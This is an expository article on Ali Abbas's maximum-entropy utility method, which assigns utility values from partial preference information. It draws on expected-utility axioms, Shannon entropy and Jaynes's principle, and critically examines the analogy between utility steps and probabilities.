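# Maximum-entropy utility: assigning utility values from partial information about preferences

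## Utility values, partial information and the principle of maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy utility is a method in decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory. It assigns numbers to how much a person values different outcomes when an adviser knows only some of that person's preferences. Ali Abbas first proposed the method in 2002, when he was an engineer at Stanford, and stated it in full in *Maximum Entropy Utility* (Abbas, 2006). It combines two older ideas: measuring preferences through gambles, and the principle of maximum entropy from probability theory.

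### Why a ranking is not enough

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between options when a person knows exactly what each option leads to, but it may not be enough when the outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She holds a ticket to Bangkok, and a friend offers to swap it for a lottery (a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each) that gives a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she should accept, because the swap is a bad one if she thinks Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff, but risks little if she thinks Bangkok only slightly better than Amsterdam.

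Average scores can be used to compare lotteries only if the scores reflect how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their ranking. Suppose one lottery is a fair coin toss between outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another is a fair coin toss between outcomes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but the second average rises to 5 and the second lottery now looks better.

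### The standard gamble and the theorem behind it

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 measured those distances by asking about lotteries. Decision analysts call the question the standard gamble: what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would make the traveller indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for sure? If she answers 3/4, and Amsterdam has the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1, the lottery averages 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's value is also 3/4. She should turn down her friend's offer, which is worth only 0.6 to her, but another traveller with the same ranking who answered 1/4 should accept it.

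This procedure assumes that people do, or should, judge lotteries by their average value, known as expected utility. By the early 1940s few economists still believed that, according to Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. The theory recovered because von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preferences alone. There are four:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
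- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** For any worse, middling and better outcome, some lottery between the worse and the better is exactly as good as the middling one. The standard gamble therefore always has an answer.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third thing.

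They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when a utility function can assign a number to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The traveller's case shows roughly why. Someone offers her an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. Bangkok is as good to her as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so independence lets her replace Bangkok with that chance. This leaves a lottery between only Cardiff and Amsterdam, with a chance of Cardiff of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 = 7/8. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, which is its expected utility. To compare two lotteries, she only has to see which gives the larger chance of Cardiff, the best outcome.

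Both continuity and independence have critics. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, which conflicts with continuity. Yet the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The objection to independence is more serious. In a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, many of them switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The change affects both options equally, so switching violates independence. No utility function fits a person who switches, so that person has no missing utilities for an adviser to find.

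### What is free on the scale, and what completeness asks

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If they were 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any comparison between lotteries, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature itself. An adviser can therefore set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 without assuming anything about the person, and Abbas does so throughout.

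This freedom makes it harder to compare utilities between people. Two people may both answer 3/4 even if one dreads Amsterdam and longs to visit Cardiff while the other finds all three cities rather dull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can't conclude from their matching answers that the same amount is at stake for both unless we make further assumptions.

Completeness requires more than ranking three cities, which most people can do. The axiom also covers lotteries, so the traveller must have a settled attitude to Bangkok against a 74% chance of Cardiff, against a 76% chance, and so on, down to a single figure at which she is indifferent. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires this much. Abbas takes the axioms as given, so in his method a "missing" utility is one that the traveller already has but the adviser doesn't know.

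### When the values are missing

Abbas lists four situations in which only partial information about preferences is available. There may be no time to ask all the questions, or the person's health may not allow it. The person may be absent or unwilling to answer. The decision maker may be a group whose members can agree on the order of the outcomes but not on their values. Or the person may be a rival, as in competitive bidding, where a firm has to infer its competitor's utilities from the competitor's decisions.

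If the axioms hold, a patient too ill to answer questions and a rival both have utility functions that nobody has measured. But a committee that has agreed only on a ranking may have no utility function to measure, and a number that an adviser supplies for it is closer to a proposal than to an estimate.

In all four situations the adviser has what Abbas calls partial preference information. The adviser knows how the person ranks the outcomes, and perhaps something more, such as a few utility values, some earlier decisions, or just the range within which the outcomes lie. The ranking is often easy to find. If the outcomes are sums of money and the person prefers more to less, the adviser can rank them without asking.

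Such information narrows the possible utilities but often doesn't settle the decision. If the adviser knows only the traveller's ranking, Bangkok's utility could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the adviser also learns that the traveller once kept a Bangkok ticket when she could have had an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility must be at least 0.5. But the present offer has a utility of 0.6, so she should accept it if Bangkok's utility is 0.55 and refuse it if it is 0.65, and both values are consistent with what the adviser knows.

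Decision analysts had studied this problem before. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* is partly about when known preferences imply that one outcome is better than another. The traveller's known preferences don't imply that either outcome is better. An adviser who wants a single answer has to add something to the evidence, and Abbas adds a principle from probability theory.

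### Laplace's principle and where it runs out

People who assign probabilities have long faced a similar problem, since they must put numbers on possibilities without enough information to determine those numbers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, Laplace divided a question into equally possible cases and defined probability as the fraction of them that are favourable. By equally possible he meant cases "such as we may be equally undecided about". The rule behind this is the principle of insufficient reason, under which all the possibilities get the same probability unless some information distinguishes them.

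Info-Metrics' *Three Sided Dice* uses the example of a die with three faces, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Under Laplace's principle, someone who knows nothing else about the die should give each face a probability of 1/3, so the expected average is 2. If a friend who has thrown the die many times reports only that the average was 2.5, equal probabilities no longer fit, and Laplace's principle does not determine which probabilities should replace them. They could be (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0, 0.75) or any of infinitely many other lists with the same average.

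### Entropy

To choose among such lists one needs a measure of how evenly a list is spread. Claude Shannon published one in 1948, in a paper on communication, and called it entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where a probability of zero contributes nothing. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit; with base 2 the unit is the bit. For the even list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. For (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A list that puts all the probability on one possibility has an entropy of zero. Among lists of a given length, the even one always scores highest.

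Other formulas also peak at the even list. Shannon derived this one from three requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of possibilities when the list is even, and it should be the same whether a choice is made in one go or in stages. To make the choice in stages for the list (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), one can first toss a coin between the first possibility and the other two, which contributes 1 bit, and then, half of the time, toss again between the remaining two, which adds half a bit on average. The total is 1.5 bits, as before. Shannon proved that only his formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

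The measure soon spread well beyond communication, faster than Shannon liked. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Shannon published a short piece in 1956, "The Bandwagon", urging moderation in applying information theory to other fields.

### Jaynes's extension

The physicist Edwin Jaynes carried it into another field the following year. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) proposed the principle of maximum entropy, a general rule for assigning probabilities. Under this rule, one chooses the list with the highest entropy among all those that fit the information. The result is as even as the information allows, so with no information it is Laplace's even list. Jaynes described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

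The three-sided die is small enough to solve by hand. If the probability of a 1 is t, then the probability of a 3 must be t + 0.5 and that of a 2 must be 0.5 − 2t for the probabilities to sum to one and the average to be 2.5. This leaves only t to be chosen, between 0 and 0.25.

| Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
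| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.295 |
| 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 1.300 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.811 |

Setting the slope of the entropy to zero shows that the square of the middle probability must equal the product of the outer two. In other words, each probability is the same multiple of the one before it, here about 2.3. This gives the third row, which differs little from the second. The friend's report is as consistent with 0.6 as with 0.616 for the probability of a 3, and only the maximum-entropy rule selects 0.616.

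The same pattern holds for larger problems. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces an exercise from Jaynes's 1962 Brandeis lectures, in which a six-sided die has averaged 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The maximum-entropy probabilities rise from about 0.054 for a 1 to 0.348 for a 6, and each is about 1.45 times the one before it.

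Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, restricted the principle to "testable" information, one of two limits he set that matter for applying it to utilities. Information is testable if any proposed list of probabilities either clearly agrees with it or clearly doesn't. A reported average is testable, but the news that someone was very pleased to hear that a quantity might exceed 100 isn't, even if that person has good judgment.

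The other limit, Jaynes concluded, is that the principle predicts reliably only where the probabilities come out sharply peaked. He worked through a problem about the position of an impurity atom in a crystal, where experiments had supplied just one average. The principle gave a best estimate of 0.48 for the quantity he wanted, but the probabilities were so spread out that he would say only that the true value was reasonably likely to lie between 0.13 and 0.83.

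Abbas proposes applying this rule to preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steps in utility from each outcome to the next better one are never negative and sum to one, just as probabilities do, so we can compute their entropy and find the most even steps that fit what the adviser knows. A probability describes someone's state of knowledge, so spreading it evenly is a way of admitting ignorance. But Bangkok's utility describes what the traveller wants, and it is less clear that a rule for admitting ignorance should be used to fill in a person's missing preferences.

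## Treating steps in utility like probabilities

The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. Abbas builds his method on the steps between them, 3/4 and 1/4, which can be treated like probabilities because they sum to 1. The utilities themselves can't, because they sum to 1.75.

### Steps and the simplex

Suppose the traveller also considers Lisbon, ranks it between Amsterdam and Bangkok, and gives it a utility of 1/2. The utilities from worst to best make up what Abbas calls the utility vector, (0, 1/2, 3/4, 1). The steps make up a second list, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is one entry shorter because each step lies between two neighbouring outcomes. For K outcomes with utilities u₀ = 0, u₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = 1, the steps are

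Δu₁ = u₁ − u₀, Δu₂ = u₂ − u₁, …, Δuₖ₋₁ = uₖ₋₁ − uₖ₋₂.

Adding up the steps as far as Bangkok, 1/2 + 1/4, gives back its utility of 3/4, so either list determines the other.

Mathematicians call the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that have a given length and sum to one a simplex. For three steps it is a triangle, and each point in it is a different utility function that fits the traveller's ranking of the four cities. At the corner (1, 0, 0), every city except Amsterdam is as good as Cardiff. At the corner (0, 0, 1), Lisbon and Bangkok are both as bad as Amsterdam. The three steps are equal at the centre.

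Ranking the outcomes greatly reduces the possible combinations of utilities, but it doesn't narrow the range of any single one. With K outcomes, K − 2 utilities are unknown, and Abbas notes that the ranking confines them to a region that takes up 1/(K − 2)! of the unit cube. For ten outcomes, that region is 1/40,320 of the cube, but any one of the eight middle outcomes, taken alone, could have a utility anywhere from 0 to 1.

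### The utility density

Sums of money can vary continuously, and then there is no "next better" amount to step to. Abbas uses the slope of the utility function instead. If U(x) is the utility of x dollars, scaled to run from 0 at the smallest amount to 1 at the largest, the utility density is u(x) = dU(x)/dx. The density is never negative if the person prefers more money to less, and the total area under its curve is 1. The area up to any amount is the utility of that amount. An extra dollar adds more utility where the density is higher.

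The entropy formula then becomes an integral,

h = −∫ u(x) ln u(x) dx,

which, unlike the entropy of a list, can be negative and has no lower limit. Abbas works it out for a common family of utility functions with the density

u(x) = γe^(−γx) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

where x runs from 0 to 1 and γ is a number that is higher the more the person dislikes risk. Let x be a fraction of $100. If γ is 3, the first dollar adds about twenty times as much utility as the last. This person is risk averse, which means that she values a money lottery at less than its average payout. A fair coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth only about $21 to her. If γ is −3, the density is the mirror image of the first one, and the same coin toss is worth about $79.

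One of these people would take $50 over the coin toss, and the other would toss the coin. Yet both densities have an entropy of about −0.31. A uniform density has the highest entropy on this range, which is 0. Entropy depends on how evenly the utility is spread over the range, not on where most of it lies. Likewise, the steps (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) both have an entropy of 1.5 bits.

Abbas sets out the whole correspondence in a table, which comes to this:

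| In probability | In utility | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each possibility (probability mass) | Utility step | Never negative; all of them sum to one |
| Cumulative probability, such as the chance that a die shows at most 2 | Utility of an outcome | A running total of the row above, ending at one |
| Probability density | Utility density | Never negative; the area under it is one |
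| Cumulative distribution function, which gives the chance of a result at or below each value | Utility function | Rises from 0 to 1; its slope is the density |

The analogy between utility steps and probabilities is slightly imperfect. Utility steps exist only once somebody has ranked the outcomes, whereas the colours of balls in an urn have probabilities without being in any order. A step is also the difference in utility between two neighbouring outcomes, while a probability belongs to a single possibility. If the traveller starts to consider another city that she ranks between Lisbon and Bangkok, the step between those two splits in two, even though she values Lisbon and Bangkok the same as before.

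### Where the analogy came from

Before the maximum-entropy method was developed, Berhold (1973) pointed out in *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions* that a distribution function can represent any increasing utility function with an upper and a lower bound. Berhold wanted to calculate certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the lottery. When the utility function and the uncertainty about the payoff both have familiar statistical shapes, such as the bell curve, known results about distributions give a formula for the certainty equivalent.

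Others noticed that the standard gamble already measures utility as a probability. Abbas credits Ronald Howard's *In Praise of the Old Time Religion* (1992) with suggesting that utility be called a "preference probability". Abbas presented the analogy in 2002 at a workshop on maximum-entropy methods.

Abbas reported finding no earlier statement of the analogy in the literature, and said that Berhold had rescaled distributions for convenience without proposing it. The claim to novelty seems fair for the entropy of a utility function but less so for the density, because Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, had already written a utility function as the area under a probability density. Abbas's own contribution was to compute the entropy of that density and to fill in missing utilities by maximizing it.

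In *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, Chambers, Liu and Wang (2025) found a formal link between utility and probability. They studied two ways of altering a lottery: changing its payoffs and changing its cumulative probabilities. They proved that each kind of change is characterised by giving the same result whether it is applied before or after changes of the other kind. Their theorem concerns operations on lotteries and does not imply that a utility is a probability.

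### What a step could be the probability of

Utility steps obey the same mathematics as probabilities once the utility scale runs from 0 to 1. The analogy also includes an interpretive claim, that utility steps and probabilities mean something similar, so a good rule for assigning probabilities is also a good rule for assigning utilities.

The fact that utility steps are never negative and sum to one doesn't justify treating them like probabilities, because many other things have the same form. A household's budget shares do, for example, and their entropy measures how evenly the household divides its spending, not how ignorant anyone is of the budget. Jaynes argued for choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy on the grounds that probabilities represent a state of knowledge, so less even ones would claim knowledge that nobody has. If utility steps are more like budget shares, Abbas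 needs another argument for making them even.

A probability belongs to an event that may occur. The 0.616 for the three-sided die belongs to the event that the die lands on 3, and anyone can throw the die and see whether it does. It is harder to find an event for the step of 1/4 between Bangkok and Cardiff. The step does have a clear meaning in the standard gamble, where going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok is worth as much to the traveller as a 25-percentage-point increase in her chance of Cardiff rather than Amsterdam. But this is a rate of exchange between outcomes and chances, and nothing happens with a probability of 1/4 when she arrives. According to Bordley and LiCalzi, this is why Howard and others who used the phrase "preference probability" carefully distinguished such numbers from real probabilities.

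### Spread around an aspiration level

In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas argues that the entropy of a utility function measures a feature of the preferences themselves, calling it "a measure of spread about a decision maker's aspiration level". The idea of an aspiration level comes from Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1955 that people simplify decisions by sorting results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. For example, someone who needs $60 for the last train home, and has no other use for money tonight, values any amount below $60 at 0 and any amount from $60 up at 1, so her utility function is flat except for a single jump at $60.

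Functions of this shape have the lowest possible entropy. With a list of outcomes, one step is 1 and the others are 0, so the entropy is zero. With a continuous range, the whole density sits at one point and the entropy falls to minus infinity. The exponential family above approaches this shape at both ends. As γ grows, the jump moves to the bottom of the range, and almost any gain satisfies the person. As γ becomes more negative, the jump moves to the top, and only the best result satisfies them. The level density has the highest possible entropy, and under it each extra dollar adds the same utility.

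This makes entropy a reasonable description of how gradual a person's preferences are, but "spread about" a level is misleading, because the formula measures how even the steps are and ignores their distance from any particular level. Suppose six outcomes, ranked from worst to best, have five steps between them. One person's steps are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0), so she cares about differences near the bottom of the range and is indifferent among the best four outcomes. Another's are (1/2, 0, 0, 0, 1/2), so she wants to avoid the worst outcome and reach the best one, and is indifferent among the four in between. The second person's steps are much farther apart, yet both lists have an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

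The aspiration reading also leaves the choice of rule unexplained. On this reading, high entropy in a person means gradual preferences, but that doesn't explain why an adviser who doesn't know whether a stranger's preferences are gradual should assume they are. Abbas replies that assuming a sudden jump at any particular point would attribute to the stranger a preference for which the adviser has no evidence. That is a good reason not to assume a jump at $60 in particular, but a weaker reason to assume there is no jump at all, since many people may have one somewhere.

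### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Another reading supplies the missing event. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, proposed that the utility of an outcome is the probability that it is at least as good as some uncertain target. Suppose the traveller will be content if her trip meets a standard she can't yet state exactly. The standard is Lisbon with probability 1/2, Bangkok with probability 1/4 and Cardiff with probability 1/4. Bangkok meets it with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so its utility is 3/4. Each step in utility is the probability of one of the three possible standards. The step from Lisbon to Bangkok, for instance, is the probability that Bangkok would content her and Lisbon wouldn't.

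To see that this reproduces expected utility, let X be the uncertain result of a lottery and T the target, and suppose that T is independent of X. The probability that the result meets the target is

P(X meets T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(x meets T) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. The last expression is the expected utility of the lottery. The friend's offer of a 60% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, meets the target with probability 0.6, so the traveller should still keep her Bangkok ticket.

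Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, which cover choices where people must supply their own probabilities. They proved that when a person's choices satisfy those axioms, the choices can't show whether the person is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an independent target. The case for either reading therefore has to rest on what it explains.

The target interpretation explains some attitudes to risk well. A risk-averse person is someone whose target is probably low, so a modest sure gain is likely to meet it. If her most likely target is her present wealth, her utility function is S-shaped, so she is cautious about gains but willing to take risks to avoid losses, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments. The weakness of this interpretation is that it's unclear what the target represents. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest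 that it could be what the person would get by staying out of the decision, a minimum that she needs but knows only roughly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect, but they admit that "none of these interpretations seem completely convincing to us".

If there is such a target, Jaynes's principle applies to it directly, because the target's location is an ordinary uncertain fact. Suppose an adviser who knows only the original three cities thinks it equally likely that Bangkok would satisfy the traveller and that only Cardiff would. The adviser's probability that Bangkok meets the target is then 1/2, the steps are (1/2, 1/2), and their entropy of 1 bit measures the adviser's uncertainty about the target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi had already moved in this direction by giving the target a "noninformative" distribution, which statisticians design to express a lack of information.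 This led to linear, exponential, power or logarithmic utility functions, depending on the requirement they imposed, so ignorance of the target did not by itself single out a level density.

Abbas rejects this reading. "We do not interpret utility values as describing anything other than preferences", he writes, because he wants to keep what people want separate from what they believe. In standard theory, the value of a trip to Cardiff doesn't depend on how likely the traveller is to get there. Targets can mix preferences with beliefs. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, an investor needs a higher return when inflation is high, so the same return is more likely to meet the target when inflation is low. The target is then no longer independent of the lottery, and a single utility function for returns can't represent the investor's choices. Bordley and LiCalzi consider it an advantage that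 their model allows this, but for Abbas it would make utility partly a belief about the economy.

The two readings also interpret a utility of 0.6 for $60 differently. On Abbas's reading, $60 takes the person six tenths of the way from the worst result to the best. On the target reading, $60 either satisfies her or it doesn't, and 0.6 is the chance that it does. Abbas's reading is closer to the usual meaning of utility, but it lacks the simplest justification for maximising utility's entropy.

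### Whether evidence can correct a utility

Probabilities also differ from utilities in how they respond to evidence. Neslo and Cooke (2011) observe in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* that for utilities, unlike subjective probabilities, "there is no mechanism for changing utilities on the basis of observation", nor any procedure that makes different people's utilities converge. They were arguing against the search for a single group utility function, not against Abbas, but the point is relevant to his analogy.

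Evidence can correct a probability, but no fact about Bangkok can show that its utility is really 3/4. Someone who assigns 0.616 to the face numbered 3 can throw the die a thousand times, and if that face comes up half the time, the number was wrong. Two people who start with different probabilities will end up close together after watching the same throws. An even starting assignment therefore does little harm when evidence will soon correct it. But two travellers can read the same guidebooks, take the same trip, and still value Bangkok at 3/4 and 1/4 without either being mistaken.

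Bordley and LiCalzi could answer that targets do respond to evidence. They imagine a company's board discussing the lowest acceptable pre-tax profit. One executive puts it between 8% and 12%, another between 9% and 11%, and a third between 10% and 14%. Because the executives are estimating the same target, they can exchange reasons, and their estimates may move closer together. This works only when people share a target. Bordley and LiCalzi accept that when each person has a different target, the problem becomes the familiar one of combining conflicting interests. Abbas can't use this answer, having rejected the target reading.

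A better reply for Abbas is that the numbers are the adviser's estimates of the traveller's utilities. The utilities themselves may not be open to correction, but the adviser can correct the estimates by watching what the traveller chooses. Abbas's method works this way when an observer starts with a uniform density and revises it after watching someone choose between lotteries. Two advisers who watch the same traveller can therefore come to agree about her utilities, even though different travellers may never come to share the same preferences.

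Neslo and Cooke's own study supports this reply, because it shows that evidence could count against the model. They asked 19 people to rank 17 health states, which differed in things like pain, mobility and self-care. They then drew a large sample of possible utility functions and reweighted it to match the observed rankings. When an exact match exists, one of their two procedures finds the weighting that adds the least information to the starting one, as measured by relative entropy, which is how far one distribution departs from another. When each health state had its own free utility, the fitted model reproduced the rankings almost perfectly. When they fitted a model only to the more popular rankings and used it to predict the rest, it did poorly on individual rankings and better on their average.

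The reply has two weaknesses. It assumes that the person has a utility function for the adviser to discover, which may not be true of the committee that has agreed only on a ranking. It also changes what the entropy should measure. Neslo and Cooke spread probability over many possible utility functions, whereas Abbas spreads utility over the steps of a single one. The entropy of those steps doesn't measure how much the adviser knows. If the adviser knows for certain that Bangkok is exactly halfway in utility between Amsterdam and Cardiff, the steps are (1/2, 1/2), which have the highest entropy that two steps can have. If the adviser knows for certain that the traveller likes Bangkok as much as Cardiff, the steps are (1, 0), which have an entropy of zero. The entropy of the adviser's probabilities over the whole simplex would measure the adviser's uncertainty, but spreading those probabilities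 evenly and then averaging is a different procedure from making the steps even. The two procedures give the same utilities when the adviser knows only the ranking, but they can disagree once the adviser learns more.

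## When only the ranking is known

In the simplest case for Abbas's method, the adviser knows only the order of the outcomes. The method then makes the utility steps between consecutive outcomes equal. Abbas derives this result in two ways, by averaging over every utility function that fits the ranking and by picking the one with the most even steps.

### Averaging over the possibilities

The ranking of K outcomes does not show where in the simplex the person's K − 1 steps lie, so Abbas treats all points as equally likely. The steps therefore follow a Dirichlet distribution with all K − 1 parameters equal to one. Each step then follows a Beta(1, K − 2) distribution with mean 1/(K − 1), and Abbas assigns that mean to every step.

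Drawing random numbers gives the same result. With five outcomes, three utilities between 0 and 1 are missing. Three numbers drawn at random from that range and then sorted give one utility function that fits the ranking, and every other such function was equally likely. Over many draws, the lowest number averages 0.25, the middle one 0.5 and the highest 0.75. The assigned utilities are therefore (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1).

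Abbas uses the mean because Howard had argued that it is the natural number to assign to an uncertain quantity. A more specific reason is that a lottery's expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so averaging it over all the possible utility functions gives the same number as calculating it from the average utilities. An adviser who uses the means therefore chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, averaged over the utility functions the client might have. Medians can fail to give a proper scale. With five outcomes, the median of each of the four steps is about 0.21, and together they add up to only 0.83 instead of 1.

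Dionisio and Reis (2007), in *Utility function estimation*, repeat the argument and hold that treating all points as equally likely adds nothing to the ranking. That isn't quite right, because the uniform distribution also implies how uneven the steps are likely to be. With five outcomes, the largest of the four steps averages 0.52 and the smallest 0.06. An adviser who accepts this distribution expects the person's steps to be quite unequal, but can't tell which is the largest.

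The result doesn't depend on that extra assumption. The adviser might instead believe that the steps are probably almost equal, or that one of them probably takes up nearly the whole scale. As long as the adviser treats all the steps alike, each has the same mean, which must be 1/(K − 1) because the K − 1 steps sum to one.

### Picking the most even list

The other derivation leaves out the adviser's uncertainty and maximizes the entropy of the steps themselves,

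H = −(Δu₁ log Δu₁ + … + Δuₖ₋₁ log Δuₖ₋₁),

subject only to the steps summing to one. With natural logarithms and a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, the maximum requires

−ln Δuᵢ − 1 − λ = 0

for every step. The equation is the same for each one, so all the steps must be equal, and again each is 1/(K − 1). For five outcomes this gives the same utilities as before, with an entropy of 2 bits.

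Averaging also lets the adviser estimate how rough the numbers are. The middle outcome of five has a mean utility of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a true value of 0.3 or 0.7 wouldn't be surprising. Maximizing entropy also gives 0.5, but without a margin of error.

A third method gives the same result as both when only the ranking is known. *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019), which criticises Abbas's method in other cases, proposes averaging the simplex's corners. For three steps the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the average is a third for each step.

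### The principle of insufficient preference

In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas calls the rule the "principle of insufficient preference", after Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Under this rule, an adviser should assign equal steps unless information about the person's preferences, beyond the order of the outcomes, suggests otherwise. Abbas argues that the order gives no reason to make one step larger than another, so unequal steps would imply knowledge that the adviser doesn't have. He calls the resulting utilities "unbiased" in this sense, and adds that they match what a decision analyst would assign by intuition.

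As with the jump at $60, this is a better reason not to favour any particular step than to believe that the steps are equal. The averaging derivation avoids this problem because it implies only that the adviser's expectations for the steps are equal.

The intuition is also less reliable than Abbas suggests. Suppose the outcomes are $0, $10 and $100. The ranking alone gives $10 a utility of 1/2. But if the adviser treats money as a continuous range and maximizes the entropy of the utility density, the density is uniform and $10 gets a utility of 1/10. Most analysts would find 1/10 more sensible, even though the adviser has learned only how far apart the outcomes are in dollars and nothing more about the person's preferences.

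An example that Abbas uses for another purpose shows how much equal steps can matter. Kim must decide whether to hold a party outdoors, on the porch or indoors before she knows the weather. The problem, which Howard devised for teaching, includes a full set of utilities, so we can compare them with those an adviser would assign from her ranking alone.

| Outcome | Kim's utility | Utility from equal steps |
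|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, sunny | 1 | 1 |
| Porch, sunny | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Indoors, rainy | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Indoors, sunny | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| Porch, rainy | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Outdoors, rainy | 0 | 0 |

No equal-step utility differs from Kim's own by more than 0.17, but the advice changes a lot. If the chance of sun is 70%, the expected utilities under Kim's own values are 0.76 for the porch, 0.70 for outdoors and 0.60 for indoors, so she should choose the porch. Equal steps give outdoors 0.70, the porch 0.62 and indoors 0.46, which favors outdoors. Under Kim's own utilities, the porch is best whenever the chance of sun is between about 48% and 86%. With equal steps, the porch is never the single best choice, because outdoors is best above 50% and indoors is best below it.

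### Shannon's requirements, applied to preferences

Equal utility steps also maximize one minus the sum of their squares. Abbas prefers entropy because it meets Shannon's three requirements, which he restates for utility steps.

Abbas's first requirement is that the measure should grow with the number of outcomes when the steps are equal. This makes sense for probabilities, since someone who faces six equally likely results is more uncertain than someone who faces two, but it is harder to justify for preferences. If the traveller's adviser adds a city to the list and keeps the steps equal, the entropy rises even though nothing about the traveller has changed. The requirement does little harm when the adviser only compares lists of the same length.

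Continuity, the requirement that the measure change smoothly, is easy to accept, but many other measures also meet it, including the one based on squares.

The last requirement is the most restrictive. Abbas describes it as the condition that the order of calculation shouldn't matter, and illustrates it with the steps (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Merging the last two steps gives (0.25, 0.75), with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two parts of the merged step are in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, which have an entropy of 0.92 bits. Multiplying this by 0.75, the size of the merged step, and adding 0.81 gives 1.5 again.

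The measure based on squares also gives a consistent total if the part within the merged step is multiplied by the square of 0.75. The measure is 0.625 for the three separate steps. Merging gives 0.375, and the part within the merged step adds 0.5625 × 4/9 = 0.25, which brings the total back to 0.625. So consistency alone doesn't single out entropy. Deriving Shannon's formula also requires the weight to be 0.75 itself.

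In probability, that weight makes sense because it is the chance that the second question will arise. If a draw has a 75% chance of landing in a group, then 75% of the time one needs to ask which member of the group was drawn. Merging two utility steps, however, only removes the outcome between them from the list. Nothing happens with a probability of 0.75, so it isn't clear why a measure of preferences should use this weight.

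When only the ranking is known, the choice of measure doesn't matter, because both measures lead to equal steps. It matters only when the adviser has further information that rules out equal steps.

### Adding an outcome that nobody can get

A more serious problem is that the assigned utilities depend on which outcomes the adviser lists. With only the traveller's original three cities on the list, equal steps give Bangkok a utility of 0.5. Her friend's offer of a 60% chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.6, so the adviser tells her to swap her Bangkok ticket for it.

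The adviser adds Lisbon to the list, and the traveller ranks it between Amsterdam and Bangkok. Neither the ticket nor the offer can take her to Lisbon. But the ranking now has three steps instead of two, so Bangkok's utility rises to 2/3 and the adviser tells her to keep the ticket. If she had ranked Lisbon between Bangkok and Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have fallen to 1/3.

With K outcomes listed, the utility of an outcome is the number ranked below it divided by K − 1. An adviser can bring Bangkok's utility close to any value between 0 and 1 by adding enough cities in the right places. Splitting an outcome has the same effect. If the traveller slightly prefers going to Amsterdam by train to going there by plane, listing the two separately also raises Bangkok's utility to 2/3.

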